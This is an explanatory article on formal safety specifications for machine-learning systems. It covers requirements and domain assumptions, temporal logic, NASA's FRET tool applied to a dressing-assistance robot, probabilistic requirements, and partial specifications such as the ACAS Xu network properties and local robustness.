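# Formal safety specifications for machine-learning systems: requirements, assumed bounds and violations

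## What is a formal safety specification, and why are learning systems hard to specify?

A formal safety specification states, in logic or mathematics, what a system must never do and the conditions under which that requirement has to hold. Engineers write one so that a computer can check whether the system meets it. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure, in which a verification tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check, and reports whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the tool usually provides a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. Chip designers use such tools routinely, but the result is only as reliable as the two models and the stated property.

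Many systems now contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from data. For example, a training procedure may take photographs with the pedestrians marked and adjust a neural network until its outputs roughly match the marks. Nobody writes down the rule by which the network tells a pedestrian from a lamp post. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "specification bottleneck" in such systems when they control physical equipment: proofs, tests and run-time checks all need a stated criterion, but safety requirements "rarely arrive as complete formal specifications". Part of this problem is much older than machine learning.

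### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

In the 1990s the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out what a specification has to do with the world outside the computer. Zave dates their first joint paper on it to 1992 and the full framework to "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains the idea with a lift. The customer wants the lift to come when somebody presses the button. That is a requirement: a condition on the world, which one can state without mentioning software at all. The software touches the world at only a few points, such as the motor switch and the sensors at each floor, and a specification states what the machine must do at those points. Facts about the building bridge the gap. If the motor starts with its polarity set upwards, the car begins to rise within 0.2 seconds; if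 the motor stops, the car travels another 8 inches. Facts of this kind are the domain assumptions. The three fit together in one relation:

D, S ⊨ R

The domain assumptions D and the specification S together entail the requirement R, meaning that R is true in any world where D is true and the machine satisfies S. (Jackson uses the letter E for the assumptions.) The deduction may use nothing else, so any other fact about the building that an engineer needs to get from S to R belongs in D. Van Lamsweerde adds in *From Worlds to Machines* that the statements must be consistent with each other. This matters because contradictory assumptions entail every statement, including R.

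In an invented example of this relation, a warehouse robot carries parcels among people at up to 1.5 metres per second. A camera feeds a neural network, the person-detector, which outputs a single on/off signal. A conventional program, the speed controller, reads the signal and commands the wheels. For now, the controller counts as the machine, and everything else, including the detector, counts as its environment.

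- **Requirement R:** whenever a person is within 2 metres of the robot, the robot moves at 0.3 metres per second or less.
- **Specification S:** no later than 0.1 seconds after the signal comes on, and until it goes off, the controller commands at most 0.3 metres per second.
- **Detection assumption:** the signal is on whenever a person is within 4 metres.
- **Braking assumption:** the wheels come down to the commanded speed within 0.5 seconds and stay there.
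- **Approach assumption:** the gap between the robot and any person shrinks by at most 3 metres per second, and every run starts with nobody within 4 metres.

The last three items make up D, and R follows from D and S by arithmetic. The signal turns on when a person crosses the 4-metre line. The controller and wheels together take 0.6 seconds to slow the robot, during which the gap shrinks by at most 1.8 metres. The person is therefore still at least 2.2 metres away when the robot has slowed down, and the robot stays slow until that person is more than 4 metres away again. If worn brakes took 0.7 seconds, the gap could fall to 1.6 metres and R would no longer be guaranteed.

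Suppose a worker crouches in the aisle to pick up a label. The training photographs showed people standing and walking, and the signal stays off. The robot passes an arm's length away at full speed, violating R. The controller still satisfies S, because S requires a slow command only when the signal is on. A programmer would find no bug in the controller's code, because the error was in the detection assumption, which was false.

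Jackson distinguishes failures like this, where the result may be disastrous even though the software satisfies its specification, from programming errors such as those in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. Van Lamsweerde gives a possible real example, a serious incident in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. The braking logic may have relied on an unstated assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway, but a tyre can slide on a film of water without turning. In van Lamsweerde's other example, a car releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens when the driver wants to leave, but the air conditioning also speeds up the engine.

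In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) report a problem in simulation similar to that of the crouching worker. They connected a learned pedestrian detector to a braking controller with fixed rules, then varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and crossing direction. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, who look small to the camera, some where the pedestrian crossed from left to right, and some with bad weather. They take this to mean that a system can satisfy R under the assumptions its developers had in mind but violate it under others that its intended use equally allows.

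### Traces, safety properties and temporal logic

To say exactly when a system has failed, one needs a trace, which is the sequence of states in one run. For the robot, each state could hold the time, the speed, the detector's signal and the distance to the nearest person. The robot's own log cannot supply that distance, because when the detector misses the crouching worker, the log shows an empty aisle. Anyone with the log can check S, but checking R requires an independent measurement of where the people were.

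Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define a property as a set of infinite traces (a run that stops counts as infinite by repeating its last state). A system has the property if all its traces lie in the set. A safety property then rules out some "bad thing" that, once it has happened, nothing can repair. Formally, P is a safety property if for every trace σ outside P there is some number of steps k such that, for every continuation ρ,

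σ[1..k] · ρ ∉ P

where σ[1..k] is the first k states of σ and the dot joins two sequences end to end. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls σ[1..k] a bad prefix. The robot's requirement R is a safety property. The instant it does 1.5 metres per second beside a person settles the matter, however carefully it drives for the rest of the day.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite prefix of a trace can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later. An example is "The robot eventually delivers its parcel". Without a requirement like this, a robot that never leaves its charging point would meet its specification, because it always satisfies R. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

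"Safety" is a technical word here and does not line up with harm. First-come-first-served is a safety property on Alpern and Schneider's list, though serving customers out of order injures nobody. On the other side, "a robot that has pinned someone against a rack eventually backs away" is a liveness property, though it plainly concerns safety. Add a deadline, "backs away within 2 seconds", and it becomes a safety property, because a clock that reads more than 2 seconds with the person still pinned completes a bad prefix. Anyone who cares about the person will want the deadline. (A recording that breaks off after one second leaves the question open.)

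Temporal logic gives these statements a compact notation. It adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if".

| Operator | Written | True now if | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | G p | p holds now and at every later moment | the speed stays at or below 1.5 m/s |
| eventually | F p | p holds now or at some later moment | the robot reaches the dock |
| next | X p | p holds in the next state of the trace | the brake light is on in the next state |
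| until | p U q | q holds at some moment, and p at every moment before it | the robot stands still until the hatch closes |
| within t seconds | F[0,t] p | p holds at some moment in the next t seconds | the robot backs away within 2 seconds |

"Until" makes a demand of each kind: the hatch must close eventually, and the robot must not move before it does. The robot's requirement R needs only "always":

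G (distance ≤ 2 → speed ≤ 0.3)

The formula means "always, if the nearest person is at most 2 metres away, then the robot's speed is at most 0.3 metres per second." The arrow is a plain "if … then", so when nobody is within 2 metres, any speed satisfies the formula.

Contracts extend these formulas from whole systems to their components. A contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee, and the component must deliver the guarantee if the assumption holds. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry give the classic example of a procedure in a program, which assumes something about its starting state and guarantees something about its final state. The detector might have a contract that assumes a lit aisle and a person in full view of the camera, and guarantees that the signal is on whenever such a person is within 4 metres. If a power cut darkens the aisle, the detector can miss someone without violating its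 contract, because the assumption no longer holds. The robot may still hit that person, so another part of the system has to keep the aisle lit or stop the robot when the lighting fails.

Contracts let engineers check each part by whatever method suits it and then combine the results. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a rover whose four subsystems are linked by assumptions and guarantees. It also lists languages for specifying perception components as something researchers still need to develop.

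### What learning changes

The warehouse argument treated the detector as part of the environment, but the people who build the detector presumably want a specification for it too. Jackson points out that the line between machine and environment is relative. For the developers of an operating-system kernel, the other programs on the same computer are part of the environment. We can therefore redraw the line to include the detector in the machine. The interface is then the camera image, and the specification has to state, in terms of pixel values, when the signal must be on.

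Jackson had good reason to expect formality at the interface. Engineers built the keyboard so that nobody argues over whether a particular key was pressed, whereas people may argue over whether one car hit another. A camera image is just as exact as a key press, since each pixel is a number, but nobody has a formula over those numbers that picks out the images with a person in them. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry judge that formally defining each type of road user would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. Nobody could list the right answer for every image either, because in their example each colour image measures 1000 by 600 pixels, so there are 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible images, a number with more than four million digits.

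*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) describes the same gap between a requirement such as "Always detect pedestrians" and a network that processes raw pixels. It adds that requirements on learned components also have to cover uncertainty and levels of confidence. The gap also exists for programs that handle text. A clerk can understand "Never disclose a customer's medical history", but a program receives and produces strings of characters, and no simple test on those characters determines what counts as disclosure.

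In practice, developers use labelled data in place of the missing definition. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a trained model as behaving like "a learned specification derived from data", which means the system can misbehave even when its code is correct. The data itself is not a specification, because it determines which outputs are acceptable only for the inputs it contains, whereas a specification does so for every possible input. Two detectors can agree on all 50,000 warehouse photographs in a dataset and still disagree about the crouching worker, and the dataset does not determine which is right. The labels can also be wrong. An engineer who corrects the label on a mannequin marked as a person is relying on the detector's purpose, which is written down outside the data, if at all.

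Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, proposes including the data in the formula. Traditional verification shows that a program M has a property P in an environment E, written E, M ⊨ P. For a learned model, Wing writes D, M ⊨ P, where D is the data (not the domain assumptions), including data that the model has not yet received. P needs to hold only for the input distributions that the real world produces, so somebody has to specify which those are. Wing recognizes that this can be circular, because the assumptions about unseen data may well be the ones used to build the model. Wing suggests either checking the description of the data by separate statistical methods or starting from a description small enough to inspect by hand and refining it. Both would help, but the description still could not be proved. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the point to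 Zave and Jackson's relation. With a learned component, the domain assumptions have to include the claim that the training data are true and representative of the real world, and only observation can support that claim.

Correctness also becomes a matter of degree. Berry imagines a program that searches 1000 images, 200 of which contain a stop sign. It returns 400 images, 190 of which contain one. Its recall (the share of the stop signs it found) is 95%, and its precision (the share of its answers that are right) is 47.5%. This is useful to people assembling a training set, who have to look through only 400 images instead of 1000. A self-driving car with the same precision would make many needless stops and surprise the drivers behind it. Berry concludes that a specification for such a task consists of the measures, their acceptable values and the facts about the context that justify those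 values, and suggests human performance as one possible threshold.

That is sensible, but an average is a poor way to judge whether a requirement always holds. Suppose the warehouse detector processes ten images per second and misses a person in one image out of a thousand. If the misses fall at random, each usually lasts a tenth of a second, and a controller could easily bridge the gaps. But the detector would have the same miss rate if it missed the crouching worker for ten seconds in a row, which is 100 images, and made no other mistake in 100,000 images.

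It therefore matters whether a requirement applies to the whole system or to the learned component. Seshia, Desai and colleagues argue in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that engineers can state the system's requirement precisely even where they cannot state the network's. In their example, an emergency braking system must always keep a moving vehicle more than a fixed minimum distance from any object around it. The robot's R is the same kind of requirement. It contains the word "person", but the word refers to people in the aisle, whom an inspector with a tape measure can find, so nobody has to define them in pixels.

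The detector can make an error without violating R, for example by missing someone while the robot is parked. R can also be violated when the detector works perfectly, if the floor is wet and the wheels take too long to slow the robot. A test score for the detector is therefore evidence about R only when combined with everything else in D. For the detector alone, engineers have to use a partial specification, which is a set of properties that any correct detector would have, such as giving the same answer when the picture gets slightly darker.

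## How are safety requirements elicited and turned into formulas?

The warehouse robot's requirement R already specified a distance and a speed, but engineers on a real project start with much less. They usually list what could go wrong, write in ordinary English what the system should do about each danger, and only then look for a formula. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) applies this process to a robot that helps people get dressed, and records the steps in enough detail to show where each part of a formula came from.

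### Looking for hazards

The two-armed robot helps a person into a jacket or surgical gown. It asks whether the person wants help, finds the garment, picks it up, brings it over and guides the person's arms into the sleeves, then asks the person to confirm that the job is done. Safety standards for industrial robots mostly treat contact with a human as something to avoid, but this robot has to touch people to dress them.

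In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) carried out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways in which the system could hurt someone. For the robot's own errors, they used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). They drew a flowchart of the robot's program and used five guide words to consider how each step might go wrong. An invented example of such a step is "register that the user's hand has come through the sleeve".

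| Guide word | Meaning | What could happen at this step |
|---|---|---|
| omission | the step does not happen | the robot never registers the hand and keeps pulling |
| commission | the step happens when it should not | the robot registers a hand in an empty sleeve |
| early | it happens too soon | the robot lets go while the hand is still inside |
| late | it happens too late | the robot pulls for several seconds after the hand is through |
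| value | it happens with the wrong content | the robot registers the left hand as the right |

They then graded each result. A high hazard could strain or sprain a joint, a medium one could cause bruising, and a low one would cause discomfort. They put "annoyance" below these, for a user who is left waiting or distracted, because a user who is repeatedly annoyed may lose trust in the robot.

The guide words suited the program but covered human behaviour only superficially, so the team used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for the user's mistakes. STPA looks for unsafe interactions between parts that may all be working properly. A user might lose balance, get tangled in the garment or move into the path of the robot's arm. The team found 105 hazards from robot errors and 41 from user errors.

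Delgado Bellamy and colleagues don't regard the list of hazards as complete. It leaves out injuries to pets and relatives who come within the robot's reach. It also leaves out harm that builds up over months, because none of the five guide words fits an action that is harmless once but harmful when repeated. They suggest adding "periodically", which might lead an analyst to notice that too much help can make a user dependent. Hazards missing from the list are also missing from the formulas, because analysts write requirements only for the hazards they have listed.

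From the 146 hazards, Taylor, Rafiq and colleagues derived 146 requirements in English. Each has a label showing its origin: R for robot errors, S for user errors at a particular stage of the dressing, and C for user errors that can happen at any stage. Many were too vague to check. For instance, S17, which covers a user obstructing the robot's path, requires tracking the user's position, alerting the user at some boundary "and/or" providing an emergency stop.

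### The seven fields of a FRETISH sentence

Few people who know how a robot should dress someone can read temporal logic, so most cannot check formulas a specialist writes for them. A common compromise is a controlled natural language, a version of English with a restricted vocabulary and grammar. Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies of such languages in *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* and found that most proposals had no validation or only a small demonstration, and that few had users.

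NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, has found some, in aerospace, robotics and medical devices. Its users write requirements in a structured English named FRETISH. As Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues explain in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, the tool returns an explanation in words, a diagram and a temporal-logic formula, and it lets users simulate the formula to see whether it matches what they meant. (FRET can also generate monitors from the formulas.)

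A FRETISH sentence has up to seven fields. The example below, for an aircraft that takes off by itself, uses all seven and comes from *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025).

| Field | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| scope | the mode of operation in which the requirement applies | in auto_takeoff mode |
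| condition | what triggers the requirement | whenever incursion |
| component | the part of the system that must comply | SensorSelection |
| shall | a fixed keyword | shall |
| probability | how likely the timely response must be | with probability > 0.99 |
| timing | when the response must hold | at the next timepoint |
| response | what must then be true | satisfy incursionDetected |

Only the component, "shall" and the response are required. The timing field has ten options: immediately, next, always, never, eventually, within, for, after, until and before. If left empty, it defaults to "eventually", which is weak for a safety requirement because it sets no deadline.

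The condition field is also easy to get wrong, because "upon" triggers the response at the moment the condition becomes true, while "whenever" triggers it at every moment the condition is true.

### One requirement translated by hand

Requirement S04_a begins as "The robot shall detect loss of user tracking and immediately stop robot motion." In FRETISH it becomes:

Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

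FRET produces the formula automatically, but the translation is short enough to do by hand. Let L mean "the robot has lost track of the user" and M mean "the robot has stopped moving". Each is true or false in every state of the trace.

"Upon" picks out the moment when L turns from false to true. The logic only looks forward, so we have to describe this moment from the state just before it, where L is false now and true in the next state: ¬L ∧ X L. (The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".) "Immediately" means that M holds in the same state in which L became true. Seen from the state before, that is again the next state, which gives

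(¬L ∧ X L) → X M

This must hold throughout the run, so "always" goes in front. One case is still missing. If the robot has already lost the user in the very first state, there is no earlier state from which to see L change, and the formula so far would allow the robot to keep moving. A second part covers the first state:

G ((¬L ∧ X L) → X M) ∧ (L → M)

This is the formula that FRET generates. Here is a trace that satisfies it:

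| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot has lost track of the user (L) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Motion has stopped (M) | no | yes | no | no |

The robot stops for one step and then moves again without knowing where the user is. Because "upon" applies only at step 1, this is allowed unless another requirement keeps the arm still. The English sentence also fits "whenever", which would give the formula G (L → M), and the robot would violate that formula at step 2.

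"Immediately" is also easy to misread, because the formula refers to steps, not clock time. If the robot's controller updates its state every 50 milliseconds, the formula treats everything within one 50-millisecond interval as simultaneous. Chakraborty and colleagues say explicitly that "immediately" means the same logical time step and does not establish that the physical robot reacts without delay. A moving arm needs time to brake, so the robot can easily satisfy the formula if M means that the controller has commanded a stop, but may be unable to if M means that the arm is at rest, depending on how long a step lasts. This is the difference between a specification and a requirement from the lift example, and the name "motion_stopped" does not make clear which one the formula is.

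The word "detect" is also missing from the formula. The English sentence requires the robot to notice that it has lost the user and to stop, but the formula makes noticing the loss part of the condition. If L is a signal from the robot's own tracking software, then a tracker that never reports a loss makes the formula true on every run, just as a person-detector that never reported anyone did for the warehouse robot's S.

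Stopping may also be the wrong response. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues point out that regulations often recommend emergency stops, but that a sudden stop could harm someone whom the robot is dressing or helping to balance. FRET translates the requirement into a formula without checking whether stopping is safe.

### Who chose the numbers

Some English requirements contained terms such as "timely" and "high accuracy", which no tool can check, so Chakraborty and colleagues replaced them with numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in R94 and R103 but 5 time steps in R69, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions (S07_a) became a probability of at least 0.9. They based the numbers on the judgement of an expert on the dressing robot, who drew on experience of running dressing experiments in the laboratory. The paper reports no measurement or calculation to support the numbers.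 Chakraborty and colleagues note that FRET can reveal a missing bound but can't determine its value.

Such a choice can matter a lot, as with the 30-second limit in R103. R103 requires the robot to apply corrective action within 30 seconds of when it is needed, whether the jacket has slipped off the gripper or a sleeve is twisting someone's shoulder. That limit seems reasonable in the first case but far too long in the second.

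The 0.9 has a different problem. The natural reading is that the robot may miss one possible collision in ten, so that a robot just meeting the bound would miss about 2 in every 20. FRET turns the requirement into

P≥1 [ G (potential collision → P≥0.9 [collision detected]) ]

where P≥0.9 [ … ] is true in a state if the run from that state onwards satisfies the bracket with probability at least 0.9. But the bracket concerns only the present state, because the timing is "immediately". In any one state, "collision detected" is simply true or false, so its probability is 1 or 0. Writing 0.5 or 0.99 in place of 0.9 would therefore change nothing, and the formula requires the robot to detect every possible collision. Mavridou and colleagues knew of this effect. They decided against putting the probability directly before the response because the result could only be 0 or 1, and "immediately" brings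 the same problem back. "At the next timepoint" would have avoided it, since a model of the robot can then assign probabilities to what happens in the next step.

### From 146 sentences to 117 formulas

The work took ten weeks. The dressing expert reviewed all 146 sentences before two researchers translated them. The dressing expert then checked that every result matched the intended behaviour, and a FRET expert checked the logic. Clarifying ambiguous requirements took about ten hours of discussion with the dressing expert. Nobody counted how many points needed clarifying or how often the answers changed a formula, so the study can't show how many errors a less careful team would have made.

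The researchers split some sentences and merged others, which left 117 different formulas. S17, which contained "and/or", became three requirements: pause and remind the user to keep still when a collision looks possible, alert a user who moves out of range, and provide an emergency stop. The first has the same formula as S11, which came from a hazard at another stage of the dressing. The researchers kept the links to the original sentences so that anyone changing a formula later can see every hazard it addresses.

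Merging requirements can hide a difference between them. C05_a requires the robot to listen for the user's speech while it is talking, and C05_b requires it to stop talking when the user speaks. Both became the same formula, roughly "if the robot detects speech while it is talking, it stops talking". A robot with its microphone switched off satisfies that formula, because the formula leaves out the requirement to listen, just as the formula for S04_a left out a requirement to perceive something.

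Of the 117 formulas, 44 use "immediately" and 38 use "before", which together make up 70.1%. Most of the "immediately" formulas require reactions, such as stopping. The "before" formulas put events in order. For example, R77 requires someone to have been correctly dressed before the task counts as complete. Another 15 formulas use "always" and 10 use "within". Seven use "eventually" or have no timing, which means the same thing. No finite recording could show that the robot had violated one of these seven unless the formula is tied to a mode that ends.

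These proportions differ from those in earlier work. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) reviewed four projects: an engine controller, a lung ventilator, an inspection rover and a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages. Across the 211 requirements, the most common timings were "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint", and "before" never occurred. The difference may arise because close contact with people calls for more reactions and more ordering. But the earlier projects used older versions of FRET, some of which may not have offered "before", and the dressing study covers only one robot.

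### Could any robot satisfy them all?

Each of the 117 formulas might be sensible on its own and still conflict with another. FRET can look for such conflicts with a realisability check. *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, 2021) defines this as checking whether some implementation could always comply with a set of requirements, whatever the environment does. Engineers can run the check before they build the robot.

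In the dressing study, it found a real conflict between C02_a and S02. C02_a requires the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. S02 requires the robot to use several channels of communication before it confirms an incomplete spoken command. If a spoken command is both ambiguous and incomplete, C02_a requires confirmation in the current step, while S02 forbids it until the robot has used the other channels. C02_a conflicts in the same way with S03_b, which concerns loud background noise.

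Chakraborty and colleagues propose rewriting C02_a so that the robot uses several channels before confirming an ambiguous or risky command. They ran the check again but do not report the outcome, so it is unclear whether the change removes the conflict. Because FRET's "before" is satisfied if the later event never happens, a robot that never confirms anything would comply with the new version, though not with the old one.

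A more widespread problem was missing assumptions about the start of a run. The check failed in the first state for groups of requirements in four of the study's six categories. R77 can illustrate this if we treat "dressing complete" as a signal that the robot doesn't control. The formula requires correct dressing to come first. If the signal is already on in the first state, the robot had no earlier moment to dress anyone and has violated R77 before it could act. A reader would assume that nobody starts with the dressing already complete, but the tool's check includes that assumption only if somebody writes it down. The warehouse argument likewise needed the assumption that every run starts with nobody within 4 metres. Chakraborty and colleagues leave adding such assumptions to future work.

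The check was also incomplete. For the safety category, the underlying program crashed on one group of requirements and ran out of time on two other groups. The researchers checked each category separately, so they would not have found a conflict between a safety requirement and a communication requirement, for example. The check also ignores probabilities, so it treats "with probability greater than 0.9" as a plain requirement. This did not affect the finding about C02_a and S02, because C02_a forces the robot to confirm at once in every run, which leaves S02 no chance of success. But it would be misleading for a requirement with an upper limit, because "with probability below 0.001 the aircraft eventually turns too sharply" would become "the aircraft eventually turns too sharply".

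The FRETISH language also has gaps. The requirements use the words "valid", "accurate", "correct" and "safe", and the expert explained that something correct must also be valid and accurate, but FRETISH has no way to state that relation. It also has no way to reuse one requirement inside another, so the researchers had to edit the same recovery procedure in five places each time its meaning became clearer.

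### What engineers ask of software that learns

The dressing requirements mostly concern the robot as a whole. Ten of the 117 contain a probability. Requirements on learned components look different, and researchers at NASA have examined a large number of them. Farrell, Mavridou and Schumann (2023), in *Exploring Requirements for Software that Learns*, collected requirements from academic papers and from industry. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, give the numbers: from 770 requirements in space missions and industrial projects that use AI components, the team extracted 14 patterns, which are sentences with blanks for the names and values. They published four of them:

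- The software shall achieve an average value of X for some parameter.
- The software shall estimate a parameter to within ±X with Y% confidence.
- Engineers shall verify the requirement by measuring the average over N repetitions.
- The software shall detect a condition which implies that some event is probable.

Most of the requirements involve probabilities, often as a confidence, an accuracy or an average. None of the four published patterns describes what the software must do on a particular input. The third describes how to carry out a test. It makes sense to include this among the requirements because no single run can violate a requirement about an average, so people have to agree in advance how many runs to measure.

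Some engineers record a requirement's probability separately from its text. In TaxiNet, for example, a neural network estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from camera images. One requirement limits how far the aircraft may stray from the runway's centre line, and another forbids it to leave the runway. A separate entry specifies that the first must hold 95% of the time and the second 100%. "95% of the time" is ambiguous because it could allow every aircraft to exceed the limit for a twentieth of its journey, or one aircraft in twenty to exceed it the whole way.

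FRET could not express probabilities when the team began, which is why it later gained the probability field. The translation now goes into a logic named PCTL*, which adds the operator P to the temporal operators. The hardest decision was where in the sentence to put the probability. Suppose that something strays onto the runway in 1% of runs and that the detector never notices. Consider two requirements:

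- With probability at least 0.95, if there is an intruder, the detector reports it.
- If there is an intruder, then with probability at least 0.95 the detector reports it.

The useless detector satisfies the first, because 99% of runs have no intruder, which makes the "if" part false. It violates the second, so Mavridou and colleagues put the probability after the condition, just before the timing.

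The extended language could express 334 (about 85%) of the 391 probabilistic requirements it was tested on, which came from papers, a public benchmark and an aviation company. Most of the failures involved time windows, such as a limit on the chance that a queue fills up between 0.5 and 2 time units from now. The 391 did not include requirements that need a "reward" operator, the usual way to state an expected value in this kind of logic. The 85% therefore does not measure how well FRET handles averages, though the first published NASA pattern is about an average.

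The aviation company, RTX, supplied 21 requirements for a system that combines conventional and learned sensors during taxiing, take-off and landing. FRET could express all 21. It took about 30 hours of discussion over several months to agree that the formulas meant the same as the English, even though the people from RTX knew formal logic. One English requirement has the detector report an intruder with probability greater than "0.99%", a threshold of less than one in a hundred if taken literally, while the FRETISH version has 0.9999. In the same study, language models translated requirements more accurately when they wrote FRETISH first instead of going straight to logic.

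### How much of the difficulty comes from learning?

Vague requirements are common in conventional software too. In *FRETting about Requirements*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) formalised the requirements for an aircraft engine controller that contains no learned component. They met their industrial partner for an hour every month over ten months, with extra meetings when needed, and turned the partner's 14 English requirements into 14 general formulas and 28 more detailed ones. They first formalised the phrase "under sensor faults" as a single true-or-false variable, which made it obvious that nobody had defined it. They learned from the partner's test cases that it meant a sensor reading more than a set amount away from its normal value, or no reading at all. The partner liked FRET because using it meant working out what the English requirements were supposed to say.

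| System | Requirements in English | Formal requirements | Time spent in discussion with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing robot | 146 | 117 | about 10 hours in 10 weeks |
| Aircraft with learned sensors (RTX) | 21 | 21 | about 30 hours over several months |
| Engine controller | 14 | 42 | at least 10 hours over 10 months |

That is roughly 4 minutes per English requirement for the dressing robot, 85 for RTX and at least 40 for the engine controller. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 10 hours for the dressing robot cover only discussion of unclear points, not the expert's own reviewing. Even so, each dressing requirement seems to have received less scrutiny, and a few more hours of review might have revealed that the 0.9 has no effect.

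The projects differ more in the terms that remained after clarification. For the engine, the researchers could trace "sensor faults" to a comparison between a sensor reading and a number. The number stayed a symbol in the formula, but a program can evaluate the condition once someone supplies a value. The dressing formulas end in terms such as "potential_robot_user_collision", which no instrument on the robot measures. Software has to infer it from images and other sensor data, and the formula doesn't specify how.

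## What can be required of a learned component when its correct output cannot be defined?

The dressing robot's formulas rely on terms such as "potential_robot_user_collision", and a learned component has to decide from camera images when such a term is true. Since nobody can define these terms in pixels, engineers use a partial specification instead. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) defines this as a constraint in a formal language that all of a component's input-output pairs must satisfy. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, but a partial one may allow several.

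ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, assumes that developers start from a complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that developers with no specification cannot use about half of the standard's methods for verifying and testing software. A partial specification would let them use some of these methods.

### Conditions for being a pedestrian

Salay and Czarnecki offer one sufficient and one necessary condition for being a pedestrian. The sufficient condition is having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, and standing up. The necessary condition is being less than 8 feet tall. These conditions settle only some cases, since a person in a wheelchair doesn't meet the first and a dustbin meets the second. Even in the cases they settle, the answer is only very likely to be right, because a shop-window mannequin has all the required limbs.

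A worse difficulty, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem, is that "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". They suggest describing the body as a jointed wire frame that a program can match against an image, but the best-known model of this type still learns part of its description from examples.

Sometimes a stricter requirement makes it unnecessary to define "person". If a car only has to avoid pedestrians, it is enough to detect every obstacle, and engineers can program that with radar and laser sensors. The warehouse robot could likewise slow down for anything within 4 metres, although it would then move slowly past every shelf. This doesn't work when the system needs to know which obstacle is the person, for example when it can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles.

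Otherwise, engineers look for properties that they can state without defining a pedestrian.

### Rules from inputs to outputs

The simplest property is a rule that restricts the output whenever the input meets some condition:

for every input x: P(x) → Q(x, f(x))

Here f is the learned component, P is the condition on the input and Q is what must then be true of the output. Such rules are easy to write when the inputs are physical measurements, as they are in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the position and speed of another aircraft, the intruder, and gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advice originally came from a 2-gigabyte table. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks that could replace it and fit into 3 megabytes.

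Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks and built a program that searches for an input that violates a property or proves that none exists. Each network gives every piece of advice a score, and the lowest score wins. Their third property is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 ∧ −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 ∧ ψ ≥ 3.10 ∧ v_own ≥ 980 ∧ v_int ≥ 960 → "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

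where ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is the direction in which the intruder lies and ψ the direction in which it is flying (both in radians, relative to the aircraft's own heading), and v_own and v_int are the two speeds in feet per second. In words, if a fast intruder is close, almost dead ahead and coming straight at the aircraft, the network must not advise that all is clear. The program proved this for all 42 networks on which it tried the property.

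The proof covers every input in that range, which testing could not do. But the two aircraft are approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting, and even a "strong" turn is only 3 degrees per second. The property rules out absurd behavior, but a network that satisfies it may still give its advice far too late. Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

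Two of the other properties failed, with very different consequences. The second property covers an intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres) that flies at no more than 60 feet per second while the aircraft itself does at least 1,145. "Clear of conflict" must then not get the worst score. The program found violations in 35 networks, but people later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The eighth property says that after "weak left", with a large vertical separation, a network must advise "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". Here the violation was a real error that retraining would have to fix, since the network also disagreed with the original table. Designers of a pedestrian detector have no such table to consult when they need to know whether the network or the rule is wrong. (Researchers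 were still using the ACAS Xu properties as test problems years later, as in *UR4NNV* (2024).)

### Local robustness

One can also require that the output stay the same when the input changes slightly. Katz and colleagues define a network as locally robust at an input x, with radius δ, if

for every x′: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ → f(x′) = f(x)

The maximum norm, ‖ ‖∞, is the largest change in any single number of the input, so every pixel value in an image may change at once, each by up to δ. The formula compares the network's answers only with each other, so it needs no definition of the right answer.

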